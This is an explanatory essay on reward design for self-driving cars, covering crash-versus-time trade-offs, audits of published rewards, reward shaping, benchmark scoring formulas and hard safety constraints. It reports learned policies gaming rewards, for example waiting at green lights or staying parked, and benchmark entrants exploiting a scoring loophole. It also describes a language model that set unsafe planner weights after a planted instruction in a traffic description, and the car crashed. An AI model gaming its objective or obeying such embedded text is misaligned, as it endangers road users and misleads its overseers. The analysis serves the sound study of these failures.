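To demand one crash per 800,000 kilometres, the penalty *C* must satisfy (*C* + 0.5) × 10 = 800,000, so *C* is 79,999.5, about 8,000 times the original. That crash rate is within the range of ordinary human driving. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have a crash with a reported injury about every 430,000 kilometres and one that sets off an airbag about every million kilometres.

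The formula gives the accepted risk per trip, so the original rewards applied to 1-kilometre trips would allow a crash every 10.5 kilometres. The score for staying parked matters as much as the penalty for crashing. If step penalties lower the parked car's score to −1 by the time its trip times out, *p* doubles to 2/11 and the accepted distance between crashes falls from 105 kilometres to 50.

### An audit of published rewards

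Knox and colleagues applied these tests to research on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They collected 19 publications from 2017 to 2020, examined ten closely, and wrote to the researchers for details the publications left out. In one of the ten, collisions appeared to be impossible, so they tested the other nine.

The first test compared a car that never leaves its parking place with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through the trip. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. The table shows three of the seven, followed by the two that passed.

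| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Original CARLA driving task | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, rewarded for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving through a crowd of pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The top three share a cause. Each rewards the car at every step for speed or distance, and by the halfway point the accumulated reward is much larger than the penalty for a collision. In the CARLA task, a metre of progress earned 1 point and total collision damage subtracted 0.00002 points, the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

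The two rewards that passed went on to the indifference test. In the pedestrian task, driving and staying parked scored equally at a crash risk of 3.8 per cent on a 40-metre course, or one collision per 1.02 kilometres. (The audit's appendix prints the crash score as −516, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and only −2,342 yields the published result.) In the junction task, the two options scored equally at a crash risk of 16.5 per cent on a 20-metre crossing, or one collision per 0.11 kilometres. That calculation used a 20-second time limit, but the same researchers allowed 60 seconds at junctions with blocked views. With the longer limit, a car that never moved would score −3, and the accepted risk would rise to about 35 per cent if a crossing still took four seconds.

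Knox and colleagues estimated how far American 16- and 17-year-olds drive per police-reported collision, then divided by 37 to estimate the distance for those with a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The strictest allowed a crash rate 2,000 times that of the drunk teenagers, which implies that the teenagers drive roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision.

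The comparison is rough, and some of it is unfair to the rewards. A 40-metre course full of pedestrians is far more dangerous than an average 40 metres of road, and a simulator counts touches that no driver would report to the police. One of the seven failing rewards came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to road standards. They also had to assume a route length or a speed for several tasks. But a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error, and the ranking of a crash above a parked car does not depend on the comparison with teenagers.

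The low weight these rewards give to collisions relative to trip time came from tuning, not from a decision that collisions matter little. Research teams from eight of the publications told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their formulas, and all eight had adjusted the weights or attributes by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably.

### The car that learns not to move

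A practical reason to keep the crash penalty small is that a large one can stop the learner from driving at all. A beginner crashes often, so if the penalty is large enough, its best choice is to stay parked, and it then gathers no experience and never improves. With the rewards above, a learner that crashes on one trip in a hundred averages 0.99 − 0.01 × 80,000, or about −799 per trip, against 0 for staying parked.

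Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the objective with the method of teaching it. The objective should specify how much risk is acceptable on the road, which does not depend on the learner's skill. A company can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, perhaps one trained by imitation, or it can start with a small crash penalty and raise it to the true value as the car improves. At one crash in a hundred trips, driving still scores better than not driving with a penalty of 50, at 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. At one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty can rise to almost 10,000 before driving scores worse. Temporarily lowering the penalty is a form of reward shaping, but the full penalty is in place by the end of training, so the final objective is unchanged.

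The reply seems right in principle, but it assumes that the learner eventually becomes good enough for the full penalty. If it does not, staying parked is the correct choice. Knox and colleagues did not test the schedule and listed that as future work.

A car trained with a lenient reward can still drive well. The indifference point is the highest crash risk worth taking to save time under a given reward function, but a policy that can avoid crashes without losing time will do so even if the penalty is small. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy called Gigaflow entirely in simulation, over 1.6 billion kilometres, with a deliberately simple reward and no human driving data. It averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. The exchange rate between safety and time matters when the two conflict, as they do beside the parked van.

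### Rewards and alignment measures since the audit

The same formula applies to rewards published since the audit. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arrival, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores 0, these end-of-trip rewards alone make driving the higher-scoring choice until the chance of hitting a vehicle reaches 71 per cent, or 62.5 per cent for a pedestrian or cyclist. Abouelazm and colleagues give at most +1 for arrival and −1 for a collision at top speed, before scaling both by the same factor, so driving and parking tie when the chance of such a collision is 50 per cent.

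*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives +1 for reaching a goal and varies the collision penalty between simulated drivers. At 10 metres a second, that penalty ranges from 1 to 4. If a collision ends the trip, even the most cautious driver would set out with a 20 per cent chance of crashing. The time penalty is 0.000025 per second and applies only while the vehicle is moving or accelerating. A mid-range collision therefore counts as much as 28 hours of driving, far less than the 7.6 years at which the two plans tie.

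These figures leave out the smaller rewards that each formula adds during the trip, which can change the result in either direction. Abouelazm and colleagues rely on them, penalising the car at every step for coming too close to others, because they think a penalty at the moment of impact arrives too late to teach much. They report collision rates 21 per cent lower on average than with the rewards they compared theirs to. Their point about learning is a good one, but the end-of-trip numbers are still no guide to how much risk anyone would want a car to take, and such papers seldom present them as one.

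The measure of fit with people's wishes that Knox and colleagues had been unable to find came from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, who call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of outcomes, or pairs of gambles over outcomes, and says which is better. The reward function and its discount factor rank the same pairs. If neither ranking contains ties, the coefficient is:

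(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The driving example scores arrival at 10, staying parked at 0 and a crash at −50. A car that arrives on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other averages 4, so it ranks above the parked car. Suppose a passenger agrees with this ranking except that they would rather stay parked than ride in that car. The four options form six pairs, and the passenger agrees on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That is fairly high, even though the one disagreement is over whether to accept a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The coefficient gives every disagreement the same weight, so a designer also has to look at which pairs were ranked differently.

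The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient seems to help people who choose reward weights by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them saw the coefficient, and landers trained on their rewards touched down on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were very small, and even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

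Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, studied two ways of avoiding that labour. The first was to have a language model write the reward function. In tests that included highway driving, giving the model a very detailed description of the wanted reward often produced a result no better aligned than giving it no description. The second, learning the weights from choices between imagined outcomes that differ in at most two attributes, worked considerably better. For example, someone could be asked to choose between a 20-minute trip with a 2-in-a-million crash risk and a 24-minute trip with half the risk, which amounts to asking for an exchange rate between time and risk. In the experiments, however, the answers came from a known reward function or a language model, so the results don't show whether people would answer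 consistently about risks of one in a million.

The rate does not have to be fixed before training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each simulated driver its own randomly chosen reward weights and fed those weights to the policy as an input. A single trained policy can therefore drive cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights it receives. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system that fell short of Gigaflow's benchmark results, but they confirmed that changing the weights changes the driving style as intended. Someone at a taxi company using such a policy would have to set the balance between time and risk, and could change it later.

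### Pricing time and crashes in money

Knox and colleagues suggest that a more principled way to set the weights is to express every attribute in money. The designer estimates what people would pay to save a minute or avoid a risk, then adds up the gains and losses for everyone affected. The researchers were surprised by how much of this work governments had already done.

The main official figure is the value of a statistical life, which puts a price on small changes in the risk of death, not on certain death. If a million people would each pay $11.60 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used that value for 2020, and a designer would need the latest revision. Economists estimate the value of travel time in a similar way, for example from what drivers will pay to use a faster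 toll road.

If the passenger's time is valued at a round $20 an hour, the four minutes saved by the fast plan are worth $1.33. The fast plan also adds a one-in-a-million chance of a serious crash, so the two plans break even when a serious crash is valued at $1.33 million. This is the earlier figure of 4 million minutes converted to dollars.

Whether the average serious crash costs more than that depends on what share of them are fatal. If a life is valued at $11.6 million and injuries are left out, the careful plan is better when more than about one in nine serious crashes kills someone. Including the cost of injuries lowers that threshold.

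The decision to set out is just as sensitive. If every serious crash killed one person, each would count as 34.8 million minutes of the passenger's time, or 66 years. The careful plan would then total 58.8 minutes, only slightly better than refusing the trip, which counts as 60 minutes. Raising the value of a life by 4 per cent would make staying parked the better choice. If one serious crash in ten were fatal and injuries again counted for nothing, the fast plan would be better by half a minute. Official prices therefore make the objective less arbitrary, but a designer still has a good deal to decide.

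### Who gains the time and who bears the risk

The best argument for an explicit price is consistency. Suppose a car can slow for six seconds at either of two places. At a school gate this prevents 1 crash in 10 million passes, and on an empty bend 1 in 100 million. A car with a single rate of 4 million minutes per crash prevented slows at the gate and keeps its speed on the bend. A car tuned by feel might do the opposite, which would delay its passengers by the same six seconds and prevent a tenth as many crashes. A regulator can also inspect and dispute an explicit price of $1.33 million far more easily than a weight inside a training program. Public agencies already use such values to decide which roads to improve, and some American courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it should prevent.

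The main objection is that the people who benefit may not be the people put at risk. The fast plan saves its passengers time, but the person hurt in the extra crash may be a cyclist who has never used the service. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce risks to themselves, which does not by itself justify letting a company impose risks on people who receive nothing in return. Adding up gains and losses ignores this difference because it treats a dollar of the passenger's time and a dollar of the cyclist's safety as interchangeable.

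Pricing time by what each passenger would pay makes this worse. For someone whose time is worth $100 an hour, the break-even point rises to $6.67 million, so the taxi would drive faster past the same cyclist because its passenger was rich. A uniform value of time avoids that result, but two passengers would still double the time saved and so double the risk that the calculation justifies. That seems more defensible because two people's time is at stake, though the cyclist, who bears the added risk, might disagree.

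A defender of pricing can answer that the same people are passengers on one day and pedestrians on another, so over the years everyone shares both the time saved and the risk. This argument is somewhat reasonable in a city where most people ride in such taxis, but very weak for children walking to school or residents of a street that the taxis use only as a short cut. The delay from cautious driving also falls partly on people outside the taxi. Four drivers stuck behind it for the full four minutes would together lose as much time as four more passengers.

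A designer can keep the prices and still treat people outside the car differently. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* does this in a small way, by penalizing a collision with a pedestrian one and a half times as heavily as one with a vehicle. How much heavier the penalty should be is a moral question, and designers won't find the answer in surveys of willingness to pay. They also have to multiply any price by the probability of the harm, so if they are wrong by a factor of ten about a one-in-a-million risk, a carefully researched value of life will not make up for the error.

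### What robotaxis trade in practice

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash record of any robotaxi service. Through June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with estimates for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
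|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

People outside the vehicle benefited too, which is relevant to the objection about who carries the risk. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent less frequent than the human benchmark. The reduction was 86 per cent for crashes that injured cyclists and 82 per cent for those that injured motorcyclists.

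Waymo compiled the comparison itself from crash reports it must file under federal rules. The human benchmarks exclude freeways and adjust for Waymo driving more in some parts of a city than in others. For crashes with any injury, they also correct for the estimated 32 per cent that human drivers don't report, a national figure that may not fit every city. The reduction in these crashes ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. Waymo's rate for the most serious crashes is based on only about three events, so its exact value is uncertain. However, human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

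The record covers safety but not trip time, so it can show only how much delay the added safety would justify. Waymo's vehicles had about 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles than human drivers. At the break-even rate of 4 million minutes per crash, that reduction would justify a delay of 0.8 minutes a mile, or four minutes on a five-mile ride. If Waymo's rides add less time than that, the safety benefit outweighs the delay, even at this modest rate and without counting any of the lesser injuries prevented.

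However, trip times alone would not show how much extra travel time Waymo has chosen to accept for each crash avoided. An automated driving system doesn't drink or look at a phone, and its sensors cover every direction at once, so part of its safety advantage over human drivers doesn't lengthen trips. Measuring the tradeoff would require running the same software on the same routes at more than one level of caution and recording the minutes lost and crashes avoided at each.

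## How measures of progress shape learned driving

A reward for safe arrival alone gives an untrained system almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a car has an even chance of getting through each of the 20 junctions on its route. It will finish about one trip in a million, and all the rest will score zero, whether the car crashed at the first junction or the nineteenth. Researchers call such a reward sparse. When the reward does come, the system still has to work out which of several thousand actions earned it.

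Leaving progress out of the objective does not solve the problem. The Waymo research that combined imitation with penalties for safety violations gave no reward for progress. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, point out that under those penalties, a car that never moved would score best in traffic that reacts to it. Waymo's car still learned to drive, partly because it was also trained to imitate human drivers.

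Designers therefore reward signs of good driving at every step. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) uses a weighted average of penalties for motorway driving, covering following too closely, driving at the wrong speed, drifting from the lane centre and failing to keep right. Rewards for city driving often add a comparison of the car's heading with the lane's direction. If the system receives these scores ten times a second, it gets almost immediate feedback on whether a turn of the wheel helped.

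### When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Adding such rewards is reward shaping, and it can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that never does. The designer chooses a potential function, Φ, which assigns a number to every situation, such as minus the remaining distance in kilometres. The added reward for each step is:

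added reward = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(situation)

Here γ is the discount factor. Moving closer to the destination earns points and moving away loses them. When the discounted rewards of a trip of *T* steps are added up, every value of Φ cancels except the first and the last:

total added reward = γ^*T* × Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

The designer also has to set Φ to 0 wherever a trip ends. Every trip that ends then gains the same total from shaping, −Φ(first situation). For a destination 10 kilometres away, that is 10 points, whether the car drives straight there, goes round the block twice or crashes. A car that stays parked for ever also gains 10 points. With γ = 0.99, for example, it receives 0.1 at every step, and the discounted sum of those rewards is 10. Since every policy gains the same amount, shaping does not change their ranking. Without a discount, the parked car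 would gain nothing from shaping while a crash would still bring 10 points, so shaping could change the ranking if the car can wait for ever.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other form of added reward may change the best policy. For example, a car might earn a point for every metre it moves closer to its destination and lose nothing for moving away. On a roundabout 20 metres across, each lap takes it about 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away, so it can keep earning about 20 points a lap by circling. A potential function removes this incentive. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps around a loop may still earn something, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

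The usual driving rewards do not have this form. A reward for speed at every step adds up to a reward for distance driven, so a detour scores more than the direct road. At ten steps a second, half a point per step for keeping to the lane centre adds up to 6,000 points on the 20-minute fast plan and 7,200 on the 24-minute careful plan, only because the second trip lasts longer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the general problem that repeated bonuses can favour long trips or delayed endings.

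A potential function leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can help or hinder a program in learning that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained a program to cross a small grid with a strip of lava that had a single gap. The program saw only the cells near it. A potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance brought no detectable benefit and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. Since Φ is 0 wherever a trip ends, stepping into the lava halfway across earned about 0.5 at once, while the best safe step earned about 0.12. The difference cancels out over a whole trip, but a program early in training has not yet learned this. With the one-sided bonus from the roundabout example, which rewards moving closer but does not penalize moving away, the program failed to learn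 the task in all 20 runs.

A grid is a long way from a road, but the same arithmetic applies to any car whose training trip ends in a crash.

### Waiting at green lights

*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) describes Roach, a driving policy trained in the CARLA simulator to teach camera-based systems. Hand-written rules calculated a target speed, position and heading at each moment. The reward depended on how closely the car matched these targets, with added penalties for abrupt steering and for speed. Whenever the car reached its destination, it received a new one, so an episode (one run of training) ended only when the car failed, for example by hitting something or running a red light.

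At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earned the full reward for speed at every step. CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

Some simplified numbers show how this can pay. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step at exactly the target speed and nothing for standing still when it ought to be moving. The light is green for 10 seconds and red for 50, a crash ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99 per tenth of a second, the value used for Roach. From the moment the light turns green, the expected totals are:

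| Behaviour | Discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next red light | 36 |
| Drive on as a beginner, earning half a point per step and crashing every 20 seconds on average | 33 |
| Drive on perfectly | 100 |

Waiting is better than driving badly but much worse than driving well, so a policy early in training can get stuck on waiting. A large crash penalty can keep the car parked for the same reason. Jaeger and colleagues saw this behaviour in a policy that had trained on about 2 million samples, each a single recorded step. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped getting stuck, but the finished policies still slowed down for green lights. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres a second as it approached the light, then sped up to 5 after passing it.

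The position reward caused a different problem by forcing the car to change lanes at fixed points, even on a motorway. A route program chose the lane in advance, without regard to traffic, and the episode ended if the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from it. If another vehicle was in the way, the car had to stop and wait, but it often failed to stop and caused a collision. A policy that chose a better moment to change lanes would have had its episode ended for leaving the planned lane.

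### How CaRL rewards progress

Jaeger and colleagues' own system, CaRL, has no target speed or heading. Its reward starts from a single quantity, the percentage of the route that the car completes in each step:

reward = route completed in this step × soft penalty factors − terminal penalty

On a 1-kilometre route, a car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 0.1 per cent of the route in a tenth of a second, so it earns 0.1. Each soft penalty then multiplies that reward by a factor between 0 and 1:

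| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Away from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| On course to hit something within a second | 0.5, for the next 50 seconds |
| Harsh acceleration, jerk or turning | Between 0.5 and 1, depending on how many of six limits the car breaks, for the next 50 seconds |

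A car 4 km/h over the speed limit earns a reward of 0.05 per step instead of 0.1. If it has also broken two of the six comfort limits, a further factor of 0.83 reduces the reward to about 0.042.

An episode ends if the car collides, runs a red light or stop sign, leaves the road, strays more than 30 metres from the route, or stands still for 90 seconds. A collision or running a red light also deducts 1 point, but the main penalty is losing the points for the rest of the route. A car that crashes halfway scores at most 49, while one that finishes can score 100. Waiting at a green light earns nothing, and the total cannot exceed 100, so the car cannot exploit the reward by collecting it indefinitely.

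This reward would still fail the first test in the audit by Knox and colleagues, because a car that crashes halfway scores 49 and one that stays parked scores 0. The discount also reduces how much a crash counts against the car. For a car earning 0.1 points per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, the rest of the route is worth about 10 points. A crash loses about 11 points, those 10 plus a 1-point penalty, while standing still for six seconds loses 4.5. The car should therefore accept up to a 41 per cent chance of crashing to avoid a six-second wait. When a crash was weighted as equal to 4 million minutes of trip time, the highest acceptable chance for the same wait was 1 in 40 million.

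The soft penalties make the car more cautious than that. Coming within a second of a collision halves its reward for 50 seconds, so it loses about 5 points, slightly more than it would lose by waiting. Much of CaRL's caution in traffic may therefore come from this soft penalty rather than the penalty for crashing.

Jaeger and colleagues also set out to reward outcomes rather than methods. They made an exception for keeping near the lane centre, because without that factor the car learned to drive but ignored lanes.

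### Results with larger batches and more data

Roach and CaRL use the same learning algorithm, which adjusts the policy after averaging over a small batch of recorded steps. Larger batches let engineers run many simulators in parallel and so train on far more driving. Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy with each reward at two batch sizes, five times each, and measured CARLA's driving score, which runs from 0 to 100:

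| Reward | 256 steps per batch | 1,024 steps per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Roach's detailed rewards helped when batches were small. With large batches, its policy learned to stay still on many routes, because a stationary car earned good rewards for position and heading. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches average out the random variation that would otherwise help the policy escape this behavior, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

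CaRL's reward allowed training to scale much further. With 300 million samples and batches of 16,384 steps, the driving score reached 64, compared with 31 for the same design with 10 million samples and batches of 1,024. The larger run took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, but better settings alone had raised it to 34, so the reward does not account for the whole gap between Roach and CaRL. PDM-Lite, a planner that follows hand-written rules, still did best with 73. It had advance information about the type of hazard it would meet, and it drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with CaRL's 16.4.

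CaRL also received the exact positions and speeds of other road users and the state of every traffic light from the simulator, so its score does not measure how well it would drive with cameras. It completed 82 per cent of the route on average and often missed motorway exits. Jaeger and colleagues left the move to real cars for future work.

Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward for nuPlan, the benchmark built from recorded drives. Each nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that has finished can crash without losing any reward for progress. The trained policies drove aggressively, so the team assigned 60 of the 100 available points to getting through the 15 seconds without a failure. With that change, CaRL scored 91.3 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car.

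A second version added the scores for comfort, speed and time to collision to the reward, weighted as in nuPlan's formula, instead of multiplying by them. With twice the training data, it scored 93.9 and 93.1. In CARLA, preliminary experiments with this kind of reward produced worse driving, because the car could earn the added points by standing still. On nuPlan the car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it has to drive.

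### How benchmarks combine progress, collisions and comfort

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the simulator's current formula:

driving score = route completed (%) / (1 + Σ coefficient × number of infractions)

The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a fixed object. It is 0.4 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic adds up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route. The formula has no term for comfort. A car that completes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 100/(1 + 1) = 50.

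The organisers of CARLA's leaderboard introduced this version in March 2025 because entrants had found a loophole in the old one, which Jaeger and colleagues used for the scores above. As CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets out, each infraction used to multiply the score by a fixed factor, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Entrants worked out that they could score higher by stopping partway. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route:

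| Stops after | Old score | Current score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 7.8 | 22.2 |

This car now scores highest by continuing to the end, rather than by stopping after two collisions as it did under the old formula. The change serves the organisers' aim of getting entrants to attempt the whole route, but it also means a car that covers a fifth of the route without fault and then stops scores 20, less than the car that finishes after hitting five vehicles.

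nuPlan combines multiplication with a weighted average. In Jaeger and colleagues' account, the formula is:

score = multipliers × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

nuPlan's multipliers cover at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making at least some progress. An at-fault collision reduces the score to zero. A faultless drive that makes only 60 per cent of the possible progress still scores 87.5, so nuPlan penalises slowness much less than CARLA does.

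NAVSIM, which scores a single four-second plan against recorded traffic, has the same structure. Its original 2024 formula averages progress, time to collision and comfort with weights of 5, 5 and 2, then multiplies the result by scores for at-fault collisions and staying on the road. The second version, from 2025, adds multipliers for driving direction and traffic lights. It also adds lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average, each with a weight of 2.

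Whether the scores for progress and safety are multiplied or added can reverse a ranking. Suppose a cautious car completes 70 per cent of its route without infractions before time runs out, and a hasty car completes the whole route but hits another vehicle. The product below is CARLA's current formula without its penalty for slow driving. The sum gives 80 per cent of the weight to progress and 20 per cent to avoiding collisions.

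| Drive | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 70% of the route, no collision | 70 | 76 |
| Hasty: whole route, one collision | 59 | 80 |
| Parked: no progress, no collision | 0 | 20 |

The cautious car ranks first under the product if it completes more than 59 per cent of the route, but under the sum it has to complete more than 75 per cent. Raising the weight on collisions to just over 23 per cent would put the cautious car first under the sum as well, but it would also give the parked car more points, which can lead a learner not to drive. The product avoids this because a car that makes no progress always scores zero.

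A score calculated as a product can still penalise a crash lightly. If the hasty car only risked a collision, its expected score would beat the cautious car's 70 as long as the chance of hitting another vehicle was below 73 per cent. Nobody would propose that standard for a taxi, which is a good reason not to choose software for the road by its benchmark score.

### Weights that passengers can change

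Two research systems from 2026 let the passenger change the objective by speaking to the car. So far, both have driven only in simulation.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate requests such as "I am running super late, be super fast" into settings for a motion planner. The system can change the target speed and six weights, which cover speed, lane position, steering angle, steering rate, acceleration and collision risk. It explains the change in plain words and waits for the passenger to confirm it. The planner also applies a fixed, very large penalty to any plan whose predicted chance of collision exceeds 5 per cent.

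When the passenger reported feeling dizzy, the model set the weights on speed and collision risk to 5 each. After two requests to hurry, it raised the speed weight to 9 and left the risk weight at 5. The weight on risk relative to speed therefore fell by 44 per cent, although the passenger had not asked for more risk. The car merged into the next lane in 10.0 seconds with the higher speed weight and 10.2 seconds with the lower one. The difference was small because the surrounding traffic largely determined the pace.

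Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained one policy for "fast" requests and another for "comfort", and both stop on command. The comfort reward halves the weights on speed and on the time gap to the car in front, and it adds a penalty for jerk. The weight on time to collision, the traffic-rule terms and the penalties for speeding and collisions are the same in both. A collision therefore cancels out twice as many seconds of speed reward under "comfort" as under "fast". A passenger who chooses "fast" is choosing a policy trained with a lower collision penalty relative to the speed reward, and this applies even to crashes that would hurt someone outside the car.

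Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also had the language model set the weights from a written description of the traffic. One description included an instruction to prioritize acceleration and the sentence "No immediate collision risk is present." They applied the resulting weights while the car still had to merge with a vehicle that would not give way. The car crashed, even though the fixed penalty on plans with more than a 5 per cent chance of collision was in force.

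## Safety as a limit the vehicle may not cross

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued against relying on a crash penalty to make a learned policy safe. They argued that a penalty large enough to prevent very rare crashes makes the reward too noisy to learn from. They proposed taking safety out of the reward and enforcing it with limits they call hard constraints.

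### Why rare crashes make a reward noisy

Their example is a car learning to overtake. An ordinary trajectory scores between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, and a crash scores −*r*. Crashes with probability *p* lower the average score by *pr*. When *pr* is tiny, a reckless policy can gain more from extra successful overtaking than it loses from crashes. To keep the crash probability down to *p*, the designer therefore needs a penalty *r* much larger than 1/*p*.

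Such a penalty inflates the variance, which is the average squared distance between a single score and the mean. The paper's lemma gives a lower bound:

Var[*G*(τ)] ≥ *pr*² − (*pr* + 1 − *p*)²

For a tiny *p* and a penalty well above 1/*p*, the right-hand side is close to *pr*². The researchers had in mind a *p* of one in a billion. With a penalty of 10 billion, the variance is about 100 billion, so the standard deviation is about 316,000 points, while the difference between overtaking well and badly is 2 points. Averaging over *n* attempts divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so measuring one policy's average score to within 0.1 points would take about 10 trillion attempts. The learner also has to work out how each small change to the policy affects that average.

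The two-plan example has the same problem on a smaller scale. At a crash penalty of 10 million minutes, the fast plan averages 40 minutes per trip and the careful plan 34, with the penalty included. The standard deviations for single trips are about 14,000 and 10,000 minutes, because a very few trips include the penalty. A program given only the totals for sampled trips would need about 33 million trips with each plan to tell the plans apart reliably.

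The argument applies to programs that learn from samples in which crashes occur at their natural rate. A planner that has the crash probabilities can multiply them by the penalty and compare the plans immediately. Engineers can also stage dangerous situations in a simulator far more often than they occur on the road. A policy may also become much safer than its penalty requires, as Gigaflow did with a modest penalty. The variance problem is most serious where speed and safety conflict and crashes are too rare to sample.

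### Learned desires and hard constraints

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the policy into two parts. The first part is learned from rewards and produces what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle that specifies whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of its path. The second part is not learned and turns the Desires into a cost function. Giving way, for example, means reaching the point where two paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. The planner then looks for the trajectory with the lowest cost among those that stay on the road and never come close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time.

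If the learned part selects going ahead of a lorry when there is no room, the planner rejects every path that would come too close. The reward can therefore be based mainly on comfort and progress, without a huge penalty for crashes.

The team tried this on a double merge, where vehicles join a road from both sides and many have to cross to the opposite side. They first trained the policy to imitate human drivers, then improved it in a simulator against other trained drivers. They described the result as a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software and data. They gave no crash rates.

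The constraint relied on predictions of where other vehicles would go, which can be wrong, and it covered only the next second. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs five seconds to stop, so a path can be clear for one second and still lead to an unavoidable crash.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The same team's next model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), considers what other road users could reasonably do until the vehicles have stopped. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) first ruled out a stronger standard, absolute safety, which an action meets only if no accident can follow it. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no absolutely safe action, because any of the vehicles around it could swerve into it. Forbidding the car to be in that position, they wrote, would amount to "staying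 in the parking lot".

RSS promises instead that the car will never cause an accident and will allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. The team presents it as an interpretation of the duty of care in law, built on five rules:

1. Do not run into the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
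5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

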